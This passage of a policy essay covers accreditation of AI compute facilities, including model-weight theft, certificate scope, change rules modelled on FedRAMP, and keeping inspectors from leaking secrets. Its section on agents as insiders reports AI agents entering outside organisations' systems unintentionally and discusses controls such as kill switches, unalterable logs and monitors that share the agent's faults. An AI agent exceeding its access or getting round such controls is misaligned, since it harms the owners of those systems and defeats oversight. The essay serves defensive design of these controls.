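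| The developer trained the model as declared | Re-running random segments | The developer sealed the records before the selection | Research on models far below the frontier |
| Answers come from the declared model | Checks on randomly chosen answers | The server commits to its records before the check | Research |

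## Scope, change and secrecy when the facility houses software

The most valuable contents of a compute facility are software, which people can copy, alter or move in minutes. An animal laboratory, by contrast, changes little in the month after a site visit, and its animals can't be quickly copied and sent abroad. An accreditor of compute facilities therefore has to rethink what a certificate covers, how long it stays accurate and what withdrawing it achieves. It also has to keep its inspectors from becoming a security risk and plan for workloads that can act by themselves.

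### A building, a model or a company

Several data centres may train one model together, because a single site can lack the power, cooling or space. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can target the links between sites and intercept the traffic. One data centre may also serve many tenants, who sometimes share a single accelerator.

A certificate for one building therefore doesn't show that a model is safe from theft, because other copies may sit in buildings that nobody has inspected. It also doesn't show that the developer is careful, since another company may run the building. Brundage and colleagues call drawing such conclusions an *abstraction error*, and for this reason they want auditors to judge a developer as a whole.

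AAALAC International accredits organisations rather than buildings. Its "accreditable unit" is the administrative body that applies, such as a college within a university or a major division of a company, as long as it has some autonomy in managing its animals. A compute scheme could apply a similar test to the management plane. Suppose an operator with ten halls seeks accreditation for only one. If the same administrators run all ten from one system, an intruder in any hall might reach the accredited one. The accreditor should then either assess all ten or require the operator to separate them first.

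The best solution is probably two linked accreditations, one for operators and one for developers. An operator's accreditation would cover named halls and every system that can administer them, wherever those systems are. A developer's accreditation would cover every place that holds its model weights and the links between those places, and would require each place to have an operator's accreditation. A tenant choosing a hall would ask for the operator's accreditation, and a customer worried about a particular model would ask for the developer's.

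The developer would have to keep its list of places complete, which is hard to check from outside. Cloud companies may also move work between their own sites when they are short of capacity, as an executive at the server maker Supermicro points out in TechRadar's *Sovereign AI is about more than where data resides*. The developer's contract would need to forbid moving model weights to a site that is not on the list.

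### Between visits

A five-day visit every three years covers less than 0.5% of the days in the cycle. If the operator updates its software every week, it will make about 156 updates over those three years, and the inspectors may see one of them. If a mistake leaves the management plane exposed for 30 days, the chance that the visit overlaps with those days is about 3%. Inspectors might still find the mistake in old logs, but only if the operator kept them and the mistake left a trace.

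More frequent visits would help only a little. The alternative is to attach *validity conditions* to the accreditation, which are facts that must remain true for the status to hold. This is the idea behind the live certification that Brundage and colleagues propose for developers. For a compute facility, the conditions might be:

- All outgoing traffic passes through the device that limits its rate.
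- Every accelerator that handles protected weights reports firmware from an approved list.
- Nobody outside a named group can administer the management plane.

Different conditions need checking at different intervals. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing what changes slowly, such as governance and incident response, once or twice a year. In their scheme, events such as a release or a serious incident also trigger reviews, and software continuously monitors what changes quickly, such as configuration. At a data centre, walls and staff vetting would be reviewed once or twice a year. A new hall or a change of operator would trigger a review, and software could check the three conditions above continuously.

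An accreditor would also need to define which changes count. FedRAMP has recently done this in some detail. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes into four types:

| Type of change | Examples | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches; adding or removing capacity | Nothing |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service; replacing a component with a similar one | Notify customers within 10 business days of finishing |
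| Transformative | Replacing the management plane; migrating a data centre that holds a lot of government data | Notify customers 30 and 10 business days before starting, within 5 of finishing, and within 5 of completing the checks |
| Class change | Moving the whole service to a different certification class | Get a new assessment |

These rules replace a system in which providers had to request permission. FedRAMP (2026) made the switch optional at first and hoped that most providers on its older route would adopt it by the end of the year. Notification is faster, but the provider now decides how to classify each change and has a reason to prefer "adaptive" to "transformative". FedRAMP requires providers to keep records of these decisions and can demand to see them. It can also make a provider with a poor track record seek approval in advance.

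A compute scheme could copy most of this approach, but not all of its examples. FedRAMP treats an additional model as a modest change because its main purpose is to protect the government's data. A compute facility has to protect the model itself, and a much more capable model may attract much more determined thieves. Adding capacity would also need more attention if it meant opening a hall that no inspector had seen.

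Under continuous monitoring, a rule that suspended accreditation whenever an accelerator failed to report would suspend it constantly, because hardware at this scale fails daily. A test that wrongly flags only one accelerator in a million each day would still produce about 36 false alarms a year at a site with 100,000. The rules should therefore treat an accelerator that fails to report differently from one that reports the wrong firmware, and give the operator some time to explain either.

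The monitoring connection is another route into or out of the facility. An accreditor could reduce this risk by using a link that physically carries data in only one direction and very slowly.

It's less clear who should see the results. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an overseer could run a public tracker of audit conclusions and update it as companies change. Customers would benefit, but thieves would also learn where to look from a public notice that a site no longer meets its security conditions. The accreditor could tell tenants and the overseer immediately, and the public only after the operator has fixed the problem or a deadline has passed.

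### What withdrawal can't undo

If an accreditor withdraws a site's status and customers respond, work there may stop. This can prevent another theft but has no effect on a copy of the weights that someone has already taken. Withdrawal is therefore much more useful when a validity condition fails than after a model has been stolen.

The operator's customers may also move elsewhere. At 10 gigabits per second, copying a one-terabyte model to another site takes about 13 minutes. A service that answers users' requests can restart wherever enough accelerators are free, possibly in an unaccredited building. Moving a large training run is much harder, because few places have tens of thousands of suitable accelerators idle. Losing accreditation should therefore hurt a training site more than a serving site, at least while accelerators are scarce.

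Tying the requirement to the developer solves part of this problem. If a contract with a customer or insurer requires the developer to keep its weights only at accredited sites, moving them elsewhere breaches the contract. The developer can also reduce the problem by keeping fewer copies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it most promising to keep a model's weights at a few monitored locations, with security that holds even against the developer's own staff. But a company that serves users on several continents would then have slower responses and a higher risk of outages.

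Neither measure does much about a developer that moves to a country with laxer rules. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes making access to advanced chips depend on compliance. An international agency would certify countries' rules for frontier AI, and countries without certification could not import the chips. Within a country, a company that refused oversight would not be allowed to accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. Belfield thinks this is feasible because many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the controlled nuclear goods he considers.

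This is the best answer to relocation, but chips that a country already has will keep working, and running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training it did. Belfield accepts that the case weakens if developers learn to train with less computing or to spread training over many small sites. Governments would also have to enforce the controls, so a private accreditor could contribute only its findings.

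An accreditor also visits only the sites it knows about. Baker and colleagues suggest using satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records and inspections of suspicious buildings to look for hidden data centres. This is work for governments, because a company with a secret cluster won't apply to have it accredited.

### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

An inspector who checks whether model weights are secure learns a lot about how to steal them. An accreditor that visits every large site learns this about the whole industry, so foreign intelligence services would have good reason to recruit its staff or break into its files. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) describes American data centres as unusually attractive to foreign adversaries because of their data, their export-controlled chips and control systems that attackers can manipulate. An inspector's floor plans would also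 be useful to anyone planning a physical attack, like the drone strikes that hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

The simplest protection is a reading room. Inspectors read sensitive documents on the operator's premises, using computers that the operator supplies and monitors, and take nothing away. Companies considering a merger use similar "clean rooms". But the operator can see which files the inspectors open and guess what they suspect. The accreditor will also have little in its own files to show an overseer that later wants to check its work. The operator could keep the inspectors' notes on site in a sealed safe that only the overseer may open.

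A second option is to split the team, so that one person studies the network, another the building and another the staff. A spy who recruited one of them would get only part of the plan. But serious weaknesses often involve more than one of these subjects. One inspector may know that a cleaning contractor has a key to a room, while another knows that the room contains an unlocked management console. Someone has to put the two facts together, and a spy would gain the most by recruiting that person.

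Vetting inspectors reduces the risk for every kind of information, but it takes time and shrinks an already small pool of experts. Export controls may also restrict what foreign nationals can see, as Brundage and colleagues note. A scheme whose inspectors were all citizens of one country might be safer for that country's data centres, but customers elsewhere would have less reason to trust it.

With automated checks, an inspector can learn the verdict and nothing else. In one that Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is calculating. The check works only for chips that the auditor knows about and expects to be idle, and a network fault could also delay a response.

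*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility that an AI system could review sensitive records while revealing almost nothing about them. An AI reviewer could handle much less precise questions, such as whether an operator's explanation of an incident makes sense. But both sides would have to trust the reviewer, and the paper warns that this depends on favourable progress in AI capabilities and safety. The operator also must not see the reviewer's criteria, or it could prepare only for those. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) addresses a similar problem in research funding, where applicants who saw the scoring rubric could write their proposals to fit it.

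These methods work best in combination. Automated checks can do the frequent, narrow work, and most inspectors can use reading rooms and see only material on their own subject. The accreditor then needs to vet only a few team leaders to the highest standard. Companies can also keep fewer unrelated secrets in the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, so that close monitoring exposes less.

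Some developers have already given outsiders considerable access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company hardware and office space but may not access customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports, though METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

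Other developers may allow less. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

METR assesses risks from models, not data centres, but a facility accreditor could borrow the rule on redactions. It would face the same disputes, since a company may regard a fact the inspector needs to judge a risk as a trade secret. For example, an inspector can't estimate how long a thief would need to copy a model over a slow link without knowing the model's approximate size. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion if an operator refuses access without a good reason. This is important for facilities because an operator can easily cite "security" to keep inspectors away from a problem.

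### Workloads that act as insiders

An AI agent may have administrator passwords. Guo and Tomlinson include agents among the possible insiders at a data centre, alongside employees, contractors and administrators, because agents can act autonomously. In 2026, AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations' systems without their developers intending it, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts.

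Most controls on insiders, such as background checks, escorts for visitors and two-person rules for sensitive rooms, assume that the insider is a person. They don't carry over well to software. Copies of one agent are likely to share the same faults, so having one copy approve another's request is a weak safeguard. If the operator also uses the same model to monitor for suspicious behaviour, a single fault could affect both the agent and its monitor.

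Guo and Tomlinson recommend *zero trust*, a design in which every user, device, program and workflow has to keep proving its identity and its right to do what it is asking to do. An accreditor could turn this into requirements that inspectors can test:

- Each agent has its own account, with only the permissions its task needs.
- Agents can't alter the logs of their own actions.
- An agent never counts as one of the people in a two-person rule.
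- Staff can cut off an agent through equipment that the agent can't reach.

An inspector could log in with an agent's credentials and try to reach the management plane or the stored weights. This would test whether obvious routes are closed, but a very capable agent might still find a route the inspector missed, so the accreditor would also need the developer's evidence about how the model behaves.

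In a rented hall, this conflicts with confidential computing, which Guo and Tomlinson favour. Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of the hardware so that even the operator can't read it. This protects a tenant's weights, but it also stops the operator from seeing what the tenant's agents are doing. The operator can still control which networks and machines the tenant's software can reach, so inspectors should concentrate on those limits.

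### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains one model across two data centres it owns, A and B, and a leased hall, C. An infrastructure company runs hall C in a property company's building. The developer then serves the finished model from three commercial clouds. Under the two linked statuses suggested above, the responsibilities might look like this:

| Part of the system | Who applies | What the developer can inherit | Likely gap |
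|---|---|---|---|
| Sites A and B | The developer, as operator | Nothing from another company | Head-office staff who can administer the sites remotely |
| Hall C | The infrastructure company | Security of the hardware, firmware and management plane | The landlord's guards and keys, if nobody has tested them |
| Links between A, B and C | The developer | Very little | A cable missing from the list |
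| Three clouds | Each cloud company, for every data centre that may hold the weights | Security of the buildings, hardware and administrators | Extra data centres that a cloud uses at busy times |
| The developer as a whole | The developer | The operators' statuses | Copies on staff computers or with outside partners |

If each cloud serves the model from four data centres, the weights will be in 15 buildings. Suppose each building has a 98% chance of getting through a year without a theft, independently of the others. A thief needs only one copy, and the chance that all 15 buildings avoid a theft is about 74%. The buildings probably aren't independent, since they may share software flaws, but the developer still has to worry more about its weakest site than its average one.

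Suppose the operator of hall C replaces the firmware on its accelerators. FedRAMP's rules would probably treat a minor patch as routine. But the new firmware will change the machines' attestation reports, so the developer's systems should refuse to release decryption keys to those machines until the new version is on the approved list. The accreditor should therefore check the manufacturer's signature on the new version and add that version to the list before the operator installs it.

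If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the old firmware, waiting would be worse. FedRAMP lets providers make emergency changes first and complete the notices and assessment afterwards, and a compute scheme should too. Hall C's status would be "under review" in the meantime. The developer might have to pause the whole run, because the three sites work as one machine. Its managers would be under pressure to carry on, so they should agree with the accreditor beforehand on which faults require a pause.

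Next, the developer adds a fourth training site. The existing sites keep their own statuses, but once weights arrive at the new site, the developer's status no longer covers the whole training run. Inspectors could start during construction, when it is easiest to confirm that the building has no hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues borrow this check from the inspection of nuclear plants. The developer could then run the site for a few weeks with a model of no value, so that the accreditor would see a working facility, as AAALAC insists on doing, before the site held any weights worth stealing. The developer would bring in the real weights only after the accreditor had approved the site and its links.

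Finally, the developer loads a new model into the three clouds. If the model is about as capable as the old one, a notice should be enough. If it is much more capable, the developer may decide that it needs protection against state attackers. One of the clouds has shown only that it can stop criminals, so it would then need a new assessment before it received the weights, even though nothing in its buildings had changed.

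The accreditor probably can't judge how dangerous or valuable the new model is. It would have to rely on the developer's classification, and a developer in a hurry to launch has a reason to choose a low one. An outside auditor of the developer should therefore confirm the classification before the weights leave the training sites.
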